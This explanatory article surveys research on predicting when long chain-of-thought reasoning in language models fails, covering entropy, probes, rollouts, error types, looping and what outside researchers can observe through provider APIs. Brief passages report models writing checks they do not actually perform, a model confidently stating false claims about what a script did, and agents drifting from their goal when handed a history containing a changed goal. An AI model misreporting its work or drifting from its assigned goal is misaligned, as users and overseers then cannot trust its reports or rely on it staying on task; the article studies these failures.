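# Predicting when long chain-of-thought reasoning in language models becomes unreliable

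## What a long chain of thought is and what counts as failure

A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. On hard problems, a chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. In some chains, the model builds on a false step, invents a result, loses track of the question or starts to repeat itself. Predicting such a failure means estimating how likely an attempt is to fail, either before it starts or while it is running. A good estimate would let a user stop an attempt that is likely to fail, start again, or distrust the answer. These estimates are hard to judge because models fail more often on hard problems, so a rule that only detects hard problems can seem to detect failing attempts.

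### How a model writes a chain

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to reasoning in its Claude models, includes the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. Here, 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. Suppose a model has written "1071 = 2 × 462 +" and gives the token 147 a probability of 0.97, and 127, 137 and 157 a probability of 0.01 each. It will write a wrong remainder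 in about three runs out of a hundred. The wrong number then becomes part of the text the model uses to compute everything that follows. If it writes 157 and does all the later arithmetic correctly, its answer will be 1 instead of 21.

This is why attempts differ. An attempt is one sampled chain with its answer, and the solve rate is the share of attempts that end in the right answer. The temperature, T, controls how much attempts vary. The model divides every score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so token i has probability proportional to exp(scoreᵢ / T). Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) sampled at T = 0.6 in *How Language Models Fail*, a study of uncertainty in chains. At that temperature, the probability of the slip above falls from three in a hundred to about one and a half in a thousand.

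In 2022 researchers found that models solve more multi-step problems when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, though these early chains were short. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering. The model usually attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens of rewarded attempts more probable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews studies that divide this process into two stages. Outputs first get shorter while the model picks up basic skills, then longer as it learns to plan across steps. Other studies in the survey represent finished chains as trees and attribute the advantage of reasoning models mainly to trying more solution paths, and less to greater accuracy at each step. Dead ends are therefore normal in a long chain and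 don't prove that it is failing.

A token budget is the most tokens a model may write before the software cuts it off. OpenAI says its models may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for reasoning, and advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 for the reasoning and answer together. If the budget runs out during the reasoning, the user still pays for the tokens and may receive no answer. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists a default limit of 64K tokens in reasoning mode, which a developer can raise to 384K. When a model on Alibaba's Qwen platform reaches its thinking budget, however, it stops reasoning and answers immediately. Google warns that its Gemini models may go over or under their budgets.

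### What researchers measure

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the candidates. In the divisor example, with 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others, H is about 0.17 using natural logarithms. With 0.25 on each of the four, it would be 1.39. High entropy means that the model is uncertain about the next token, which does not necessarily mean it is wrong about the problem. There may be four equally good ways to begin a sentence, and a model can write a false remainder with entropy near zero. Thoria and colleagues take the mean and the maximum of entropy, and of four similar measures, over a prefix, the part of a chain written up to a given point.

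A hidden state is the vector of numbers inside the model at a given token and layer, usually several thousand numbers long. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as coming failure, from hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For example, if the hidden state were (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights were (0.5, 1, −2), the total would be −1, which the logistic function converts to 1/(1 + e¹), or a 27% chance of success. According to studies that Hu and colleagues review, linear probes can recover from particular layers whether a model's answer is correct.

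A rollout is a fresh continuation that a researcher samples from a prefix of the chain to see whether it reaches the right answer. This requires only the chain's text and a way to continue it. For example, if 19 of 20 rollouts succeed from "1071 = 2 × 462 +" but only 4 of 20 succeed after the model adds 157, the estimated solve rate has dropped from 0.95 to 0.20 on one token. Rollouts take a lot of compute, though, and small samples are noisy. When the true solve rate is 0.5, an estimate from 20 rollouts has a standard error of 0.11.

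A forecaster is any rule that gives the probability that an attempt will fail before the attempt has finished. Researchers often grade forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a random correct attempt gets a higher success score than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a forecaster gives success scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three correct attempts and 0.6 and 0.2 to two wrong ones, the correct attempt has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

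AUROC does not depend on how common failure is. If 50 of 1,000 attempts fail, an alarm that catches 40 of them and also goes off on 95 of the 950 correct attempts separates the two groups well, but 95 of its 135 alarms are false. Thoria and colleagues preferred PR-AUC because failure rates in their experiments ranged from 5% to 84%. PR-AUC summarises what share of alarms are correct as the alarm becomes more sensitive. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate, so a value of 0.6 is well above chance when 15% of attempts fail but no better than chance when 60% do.

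### Four outcomes under one name

Studies apply the word "failure" to four different outcomes, and a single attempt can show more than one of them.

The most common definition of failure is a wrong final answer. Thoria and colleagues use this definition: they told models to put the answer in a fixed format, extracted it with a pattern-matching program and compared it with the key. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it doesn't assess the reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess counts as a success, and a correct answer in an unexpected format may count as a failure.

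Other researchers look for an invalid step, which doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the model gets the first division right and then writes 462 = 3 × 147 + 42, where the remainder should be 21. It continues correctly with 147 = 3 × 42 + 21 and 42 = 2 × 21 + 0, and gives the right answer, 21. This chain is a failure if we grade its steps, even though it is a success if we grade only its answer. The first invalid step is the earliest one that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. It may come well before the unrecoverable step, after which rollouts almost never reach the right answer. Reasoning models sometimes retract a mistake, so the researcher has to decide whether a retracted step still counts.

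A chain may also hit the token limit before it finishes. DeepSeek marks such a response with the stop reason "length", and OpenAI gives it the status "incomplete". Whether this happens depends on both the model and the token budget. An attempt that needs 70,000 tokens fails under DeepSeek's default limit but might succeed under a higher one. Grading programs normally mark a missing answer as wrong, so a study with a tight budget can count unfinished reasoning and mistaken reasoning in the same failure rate.

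Finally, the text may stop making sense because it loops, breaks into fragments or drifts between languages. A mild form of this appeared in DeepSeek-R1, an influential early reasoning model. Hu and colleagues recount that when its developers used reinforcement learning alone, the model produced badly structured text and mixed languages, and that training it on examples first fixed both problems. A model can still reach a right answer through text that is hard for a person to read.

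The definition of failure matters for prediction because different failures can have different warning signs. Token entropy tends to be high when a model goes back and forth between two methods, but low when it is stuck in a loop, because repeated text is easy to predict.

### Forecasting and detection

Before the model generates its first token, a forecaster has the problem, perhaps the model's hidden state after reading it, and perhaps a record of earlier attempts. If 3 of 10 earlier attempts succeeded, 70% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the next one fails. The same estimate applies to every later attempt, so it cannot predict which ones will fail. Within-problem evaluation compares correct and wrong attempts at the same problem, so that difficulty cannot explain the result. A forecaster that gives every attempt at a problem the same number scores an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this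 test, however well it does on a mixture of easy and hard problems.

A forecast from a prefix can use what the model has written so far in this attempt. Thoria and colleagues computed their signals over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of each chain, or over the whole chain if it was shorter than the window. The 512-token window therefore contains all of a 300-token solution, including its answer, so a "prefix" result that includes many short solutions is partly a result about finished ones.

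Judging a chain after it is complete is detection, and only predictions made at the two earlier moments are forecasts. Detection can use more information, including the chain's length. Failing attempts tend to be longer, which makes length a confound that Thoria and colleagues try to reduce by discarding whatever follows the final-answer marker. Self-consistency, a common check that samples several full attempts and takes the majority answer, is also detection. It can warn a user against an answer, but only after the model has generated the full attempts.

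### What an outsider can observe in late 2026

Most of these measurements require the text of the chain or the probabilities behind it, and the leading American developers provide neither.

| Provider and models | Reasoning text | Probabilities of reasoning tokens | Continuing from a chosen prefix of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary on request | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Summary on request | No | No |
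| Google, Gemini 3 series | Summary on request | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro and Flash | Full text | Top 20 candidates per token | Yes, in beta |

Summaries are a weak substitute for the full reasoning because they keep the main ideas but may well leave out a slip like 157 for 147. Anthropic has a different model write them, and a request to repeat the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Both Anthropic and Google can send the summary piece by piece while the model is still reasoning, so a forecast from a summary is possible in principle. xAI encrypts the reasoning of its Grok models but reveals the number of reasoning tokens, according to its *Model Capabilities*.

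Access to token probabilities has narrowed. Thoria and colleagues could still collect the top 20 candidates per token from two older closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra lack. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* once promoted the feature, with up to 20 alternatives per token. In J_Kvt's thread on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer asked why newer models returned nothing, and a reply, apparently from Google staff, said this was intended for all 3.x models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* specifies that the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores the request and leaves the field empty.

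Outsiders now have less control even over repeated sampling. Recent Claude models reject any temperature below 1, OpenAI does not support setting the temperature while a model reasons, and the setting has no effect in DeepSeek's reasoning mode. Outsiders can still send the same problem fifty times and count the right answers.

DeepSeek is the most open of the four. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes how to retrieve the chain alongside the answer, and the beta feature in the table accepts the opening of a chain as input, which rollouts require. Alibaba Cloud also returns the reasoning text of its Qwen models. A researcher who needs hidden states has to run a model with public weights. This also removes the limit of 20 candidates. Thoria and colleagues recorded the top 200 per token from their open models, enough to cover about 99% of the probability. Most of the detailed measurements of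 failing chains therefore come from open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Outsiders studying GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 have to work from answers, summaries, token counts and whatever the developers publish.

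## The kinds of error found in long chains

A long chain can contain many errors, and most of them don't change the answer. The number of errors a study finds depends on who or what looks for them. For *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), two researchers sorted 601 wrong chains by hand, and 93.5% fit at least one of six error types. For *PetriBench* (2026), which tests whether models can keep track of a changing state, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed a sample of wrong chains, and a person merged its diagnoses into five types. In chemistry, arithmetic and puzzles, a program can check many statements directly.

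### False steps that later steps build on

The most familiar error is a false step from which the model then reasons correctly. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to an olympiad problem, which must show that the gaps between successive terms of a sequence settle to a constant. The model claims that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 except r = 1 has an absolute value below 1, so the contributions of those roots to the gaps die out. But for k = 2 the equation factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, so −2 is also a root, and its contribution grows because it is multiplied by −2 at each step. The rest of that part of the solution follows sensibly from the claim, but is unproved because the claim is false.

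Wrong steps are common in hard mathematics. Wang and colleagues used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition problems. The average solution had 9.3 steps, and human annotators marked about 3.9 of them as wrong.

In longer chains, most errors play no part in deriving the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how the steps depend on each other in DeepSeek-R1's chains on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and found that about 89% of errors were of this kind. The figure was nearly the same whether Gemini or GPT-5.1 labelled the steps.

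*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle. Only 6% to 14% of the steps that contradicted results the model had already established lay on the path to its final answer. But in the 24 Game, which requires combining four numbers to make 24, 65% of wrong answers rested on a contradictory step, compared with 1% of right answers. A forecaster that counts false steps will therefore give many false alarms unless it can also identify which of them the model goes on to use.

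### Invented facts, checks and states

Researchers can count invented facts directly in chemistry, because a program can check whether a molecule contains the parts that a chain mentions. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this for functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms such as carboxylic acids, in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*. They counted a group as invented if it was absent from the question, the model's answer and any reference answer. In one chain, the chemistry model Chem-R mentioned nitrogen atoms while working out a molecule that has none, and then gave the right molecule. When asked to turn descriptions into molecules, Chem-R invented at least one group in 35% of its chains. Even the most faithful of the four released models they tested invented about one in seven of the groups it mentioned.

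These inventions were nearly useless for predicting failure. On a scale from 0 to 100, Chem-R's average invention score was 6.4 for right answers and 6.8 for wrong ones. Replacing true groups in the chain with false ones turned only 1% to 11% of right answers wrong, depending on the model and task, while making the same change in the question turned 16% to 78% wrong. The models were evidently relying more on the question than on the chain.

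Newer models also invent facts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 made three false claims about a research project, including one about what a script did, in the same confident tone it used for measured results. The researcher confirmed the errors by checking the source files. The evidence comes from a single session and from the model's replies, because Anthropic does not show the chain itself.

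A model can also write that it is checking its work without checking it usefully. In one 24 Game chain, Qwen3-8B had to make 24 from 4, 6, 8 and 10, using each number once. It wrote 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, which uses the 8 twice. When it checked which numbers it had used, it counted the 8 once, and the only problem it identified was the unused 4.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for checks that had no effect by tracking the probability that models assigned to their answer after each step. In 314 chains with 1,704 suspected empty checks, the answer never changed during a suspected check, and its probability moved by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of these checks. They made up 31% of the steps in these chains on average. But the sample included only chains with suspected empty checks, so it cannot show how common such checks are in general. A genuine check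 might also leave the probability unchanged if the model was already nearly certain of the answer.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, instead compared models' answers before and after double-checking. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. They then took 62 chains in which a double-check had failed, cut them off at the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of them. But they used the prompt only on answers they knew to be wrong, so we don't know how many right answers it would make wrong.

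Finally, a chain can record a state that never existed. In a block-stacking puzzle, Qwen3-8B planned to put the red block on the orange one in step 6. In step 9 it picked up the orange block, which the rules forbid while another block is on top of it. It then put orange on yellow and confirmed that this was the goal. In 68% of chains on this set of planning puzzles, ARBOR's software found at least one check whose recorded result contradicted the model's earlier results. About a third of these false checks passed something that should have failed, and the rest did the reverse.

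### Losing the question or leaving a sound approach

Chen and colleagues show that a model can forget part of a problem it has already understood. DeepSeek-R1 wrote down two conditions for the letter G to appear in the last word of a list: G had to be the first letter of a pair, and every other first letter had to come before it in the alphabet. It discussed the first condition but forgot the second. The share of steps that recalled or reorganised earlier information was more than four percentage points lower in wrong chains than in right ones. Such steps were also rarer in wrong chains from MiniMax-M2, a newer model, and in wrong chains on Codeforces programming problems.

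A model may also drop an approach that would have worked. In another 24 Game chain, with 1, 7, 8 and 12, Qwen3-8B noticed that 12 × 2 = 24 and looked for a way to make 2. It tried a few ideas with 1 and 7, then moved on to 12 − 8 = 4 without ruling out the first approach, which works because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2. Sometimes a model abandons even a correct answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) includes two AIME chains in which the model found the right answer, moved away from it and ran out of tokens.

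It is hard to say how often models abandon sound approaches. ARBOR's software found an abandoned branch in 47% of chains. But human annotators confirmed only 14 of the 44 abandonments they could judge, partly because the text rarely shows whether an idea would have worked.

Researchers have mostly measured goal drift in agents, which take many actions in a row, and the rates they found may not apply to a single chain of thought. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the newer models showed almost no drift in a basic 16-step simulation, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B did. When the researchers gave the models a ready-made history that contained a change of goal, most of them drifted, and only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no drift at all. A model that doesn't drift when it starts without such a history can still drift when given one, much as it can build on an earlier false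 step in its reasoning.

### Late guesses and early stops

Some chains end in a guess. While counting the ways to fill a 3 × 9 grid under Sudoku-like rules, DeepSeek-R1 cited unnamed references for the number of grids of a different size. It then suggested a similar formula for the 3 × 9 grid and tentatively accepted it. Eight steps later it settled on 47, which was wrong, citing the time it had spent and the references it recalled.

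Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 277,534 steps of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning. The researchers labelled about 4% of the steps themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest using instructions tuned to match the researchers' labels. Hypotheses, or tentative ideas with little evidence, appeared on average 35% of the way through correct chains and 47% of the way through incorrect ones. Recalled analogies, such as the comparison with another Sudoku grid, appeared at 40% in correct chains and 48% in incorrect ones.

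The pattern was similar on Codeforces problems, where the average position of hypotheses moved from 24% to 35% and of analogies from 30% to 41%. MiniMax-M2 showed no significant difference for either. Late guessing may therefore be specific to some models rather than a general sign of failure.

The comparison also mixes easy and hard problems, and hypotheses become more frequent as problems get harder, so some of the difference may come from difficulty. It is hard to apply in practice too, because nobody can tell that a guess is 47% of the way through a chain until the chain has ended.

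Stopping too early can be even harder to spot. Suppose a problem says that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, and asks how much she makes. A model that writes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and answers 9 has done the arithmetic correctly, but it has given the number of eggs she sells instead of the money she makes.

### Wrong chains with no false equation

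In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured how many wrong chains contain a visible error, using the duck problem and 1,318 others like it. The model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, is weak by current standards and got 72% of these school-level word problems wrong. An algebra program checked every equation the model wrote and found a false one in only 32.9% of the failed chains.

On the duck problem, the model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The right answer is 2 × 9 = 18. All four equations are true, and the chain uses every number in the question, but the first step wrongly multiplies the number of eggs by the number Janet eats.

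A set of rules sorted 1,068 failures on separate training questions by type. In 23.8% the model carried out a wrong plan correctly, and in 23.7% it misread the question and solved a different problem. Computation errors accounted for only 12.7%. In another 10.7% the model never computed a result it needed, and in 6.8% it never engaged with the question. Some of these labels may be wrong, since rules cannot easily distinguish a misreading from a bad plan.

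Hegde then trained a detector on signs of error within the chain, such as false equations, unused quantities and numbers with no source. Its AUROC was 0.741, but it flagged a smaller share of the wrong-plan failures (12%) than of the correct chains (18.3%). A checker that looks only for inconsistencies cannot catch a consistent chain that solves the wrong problem. It needs evidence from outside the chain, which it could get by solving the problem itself or by testing the model on a related question.

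A strong language model can supply some of that evidence by comparing the chain with its own understanding of the problem. But Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, while GPT-5.4 found about 80%. Weaker judges miss much more. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a judge with 26 billion parameters flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented supporting fact, compared with 2.0% of intact ones. It flagged only 4.7% of solutions with a required step missing, even though the prompt asked whether the answer followed. However, a reader can sometimes fill in a missing step.

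Hegde tried the other approach, changing one number in the question and asking the model again. If Janet sold her eggs for $5 each, the method in the chain above would give 5 × 41 = 205, but the model answered 450, so it was not following that method consistently. When the model's new answer matched the one its original method would give, the original answer was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for all the chains Hegde could test this way. A mismatch was weaker evidence of an error, since it also occurred for 45.5% of the correct chains. The test can also miss an error when a model misreads both versions of the question in the same way.

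Finding more failures did not help much, because the model rarely did better on a second attempt. If a retry fixes a share R of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share D of the flagged right ones, retrying every flagged answer raises accuracy only when more than D / (R + D) of them are wrong. Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so the threshold was 85.9%. Of the 540 answers the original detector flagged, 87.6% were wrong, and retrying them all added a net eight right answers. A stronger model would probably have different rates, but the formula would still apply.

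### Tracking the state of the reasoning

ARBOR adds outside evidence by following a puzzle alongside the chain. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first labels each step as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking something, rejecting an idea, committing to an answer, repeating a result or adding nothing. It also converts the step's content to a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same fact.

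A program then arranges the steps in a tree. Each node holds an intermediate result and everything the model established on the way to it, and each hypothesis opens a new branch. Task-specific programs check whether a new result follows, whether a branch can still lead to a correct solution and whether the final answer is right. This lets ARBOR distinguish giving up on 12 × 2 too early from leaving a dead end, even if the model writes "alternatively" in both cases. In about half of the cases where such words marked a change of approach, the model was leaving a dead end.

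Li, Wang and colleagues applied this to 11,718 chains from Qwen3-8B on the 24 Game, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles about who lives in which house) and PlanBench (which includes the block-stacking puzzles). They defined 11 subtypes of failure. Repetition and further attempts after a correct answer cover what other researchers call overthinking. Underthinking means leaving a promising approach too soon, and an unsupported deduction is a step the model's results do not justify.

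In the table, "tokens affected" is the median share of a chain that follows from one event, such as the time a model spends away from an abandoned branch. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a wrong answer are twice as high when the chain contains the subtype. One column of odds ratios compares chains of similar length on the same kind of puzzle, and the other compares attempts at the same problem.

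| Subtype | What the model does | Tokens affected | Odds ratio, same kind of puzzle | Odds ratio, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | | | | |
| Re-derivation | Derives a result again | 0.3% | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Derive-after-prune | Builds on an idea it has rejected | 0.4% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Redundant re-verification | Repeats a check when nothing has changed | 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.48 |
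| Subgoal churn | Returns to a subgoal without progress | 0.3% | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| **Underthinking** | | | | |
| Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still work | 20.8% | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 46.7% | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching or checking after a correct solution | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| **Unsupported deduction** | | | | |
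| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | 4.9% | 10.12 | 10.25 |
| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its results rule out | 2.6% | 2.90 | 4.57 |
| False rejection | Rejects a workable idea for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| False verdict | Records the wrong result of a check | 0.4% | 1.70 | 1.19 |

Infeasible derivations have the clearest link to wrong answers. Their odds ratio is higher among attempts at the same problem than across all attempts, so problem difficulty cannot explain the link. For false verdicts, the ratio falls from 1.70 to 1.19 among attempts at the same problem and is no longer distinguishable from 1. The first check after an infeasible derivation caught the error only 5% to 31% of the time, depending on the puzzle.

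The figure for premature finalization is largely circular, because committing to a wrong final answer counts as premature finalization. If we count only commitments that the model later revised, the ratio is 2.11, or 1.41 within the same problem, which is also compatible with no effect. Post-answer attempts have a very low ratio for a similar reason, since a model can make one only after finding a correct solution.

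Underthinking and false rejection mostly waste tokens. The model usually reaches the answer by another route or goes back to the abandoned branch, although it returned to only 5% of the ideas it had wrongly rejected. Repetition adds little beyond the repeated steps. A standard test found word-for-word loops in only three chains.

The kind of puzzle alone separated Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, because the model did much worse on PlanBench than on the 24 Game or ZebraLogic. Adding how often each subtype occurred raised the AUROC to 0.95. Within a single kind of puzzle, where the kind of puzzle gives 0.5, the subtype rates alone scored 0.92 on the 24 Game, 0.87 on PlanBench and 0.67 on ZebraLogic. These scores come from finished chains, so they measure detection rather than prediction.

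Li, Wang and colleagues looked for warning signs by comparing the moments before a failure with near cases, where the same failure could have happened but did not. They matched each failure with up to five near cases by operation and position, taken from the same chain when possible and otherwise from the same problem, which limits how much differences in difficulty could explain the results. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its performance by AUROC.

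On the 24 Game, the classifier scored 0.91 for branch abandonment, compared with 0.56 from position alone. Models tended to abandon new ideas that they had neither developed nor checked. The classifier scored 0.78 for infeasible derivations, which tended to occur after the model had stopped restating which numbers were left. In the chain that used 8 twice, for example, the last check was 45 steps earlier. Scores for infeasible derivations were similar on PlanBench (0.76) and lower on ZebraLogic (0.64).

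Such a warning concerns the next step, and most infeasible derivations never reach the answer. It can also require information an ordinary user lacks. On PlanBench, the best single rule for predicting infeasible derivations depended on whether the current branch could still lead to a solution, and a planning program had to determine that. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test whether acting on the warnings prevents failures.

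Four language-model researchers reviewed a sample and confirmed 63% of ARBOR's flags overall and 78% of its flags for unsupported deductions. All 11 subtypes also appeared in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Infeasible derivations became rarer between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but not between 8 and 32 billion. ARBOR needs the full text of the chain and a puzzle whose state a program can compute, so outsiders cannot use it on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

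## Chains that loop, run out of budget or become unreadable

Some chains never reach an answer because the model repeats itself until its token budget runs out. The ARBOR study found word-for-word loops in only three of its 11,718 chains, but such loops are far more common with other models and tasks.

### Why models repeat themselves

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They counted a chain as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token, all nine models looped. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its chains, and the version with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%.

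Both are distilled models, meaning developers trained a smaller "student" on chains from a stronger "teacher". Students can loop far more often than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its chains, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a key cause of looping.

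One such error arises when a useful step is hard to learn and an unhelpful one is easy. Suppose that at one point in a proof, the training chains take the right next step with probability 0.7 and restate a known fact with probability 0.3. If the student cannot tell the right step from four other plausible ones, it splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each of the five 0.14. Restating the fact still has probability 0.3, which is now the highest, so at temperature 0 the student restates it, returns to the same decision and restates it again. In general, if the easy action has probability p and the student cannot pick out the right step from a group of n, each step in the group gets (1 − p)/n, so harder decisions make loops more likely.

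Pipis and colleagues tested this by training small models, with about 85 million parameters, to walk through a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a hub, and five paths of four steps each lead from the hub to different end points, one of which is the goal. In the training walks, each move goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is which path to take from the hub. At temperature 0, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. With paths of two steps, the right choice was easier to learn and the looping almost disappeared.

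A higher temperature breaks such loops without correcting the error. In a variant where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model reached the goal in 72% of tests at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The open reasoning models also largely stopped looping at higher temperatures, but the students still wrote longer chains than their teachers.

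Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn, because a model tends to make the same small errors each time it returns to a decision. In another version of the graph task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and went back to the start after a wrong one. The model learned to give each path a probability close to the correct 0.2, but some were slightly higher, and the most probable path stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub. At temperature 0, the model entered its most-visited path about 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. Every higher temperature tested raised the success rate to about 99%, with walks as short as a perfect learner's. Training on walks that favoured untried paths removed the loops even at temperature 0.

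Real chains resemble both patterns. On the letter-pairing problem where DeepSeek-R1 forgot a condition, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how each two-letter word is formed. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made progress. On a problem about multiples of 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake with the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake. But the match is only suggestive, because nobody can list the many possible next steps in these chains and their probabilities, as one can for the graph.

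OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its chains on the 20 hardest and 13% on the 20 easiest. A forecaster could therefore predict some loops from the problem alone.

### Which tasks and models loop most

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops. Of these, 300 require arithmetic, such as long division or square roots, to as many as 500 digits. The other 400 are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, that require careful tracking of a state.

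The researchers count two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens, which is longer than any answer requires. In a statement loop, it repeats a sentence or group of sentences. The table shows the share of chains that looped. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | All loops on LoopBench | All loops on AIME 2025 |
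|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
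| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

Numerical loops occur in models of every type, while statement loops occur mostly in open reasoning models. Larger size reduces looping less consistently here than in the AIME experiments at temperature 0, because the looping rate falls with size among the distilled Qwen models but not among the Qwen3 models. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B loops less than Qwen3-8B, so distillation doesn't always cause heavy looping.

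LoopBench rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. The 7B model that looped on 62% of these tasks looped on only two of the 30 AIME problems. The results for closed models are dated, because Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far behind the models of late 2026. They may also leave out loops in the hidden reasoning, because Anthropic and Google do not show the full chain.

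### How a statement loop begins

A chain can start to loop before it repeats itself word for word. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states in each sentence of a looping chain and sorted the sentences into 200 groups of similar ones. In their example chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, the model began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Many of these sentences expressed doubt or proposed retrying something that had already failed.

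In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal chains, words such as "But" and "Wait" also became more frequent just before the repetition. Token entropy tends to be high at such words and drops towards zero once verbatim repetition starts. Low entropy can therefore reveal a loop that has begun, but an alarm triggered by it will not give advance warning.

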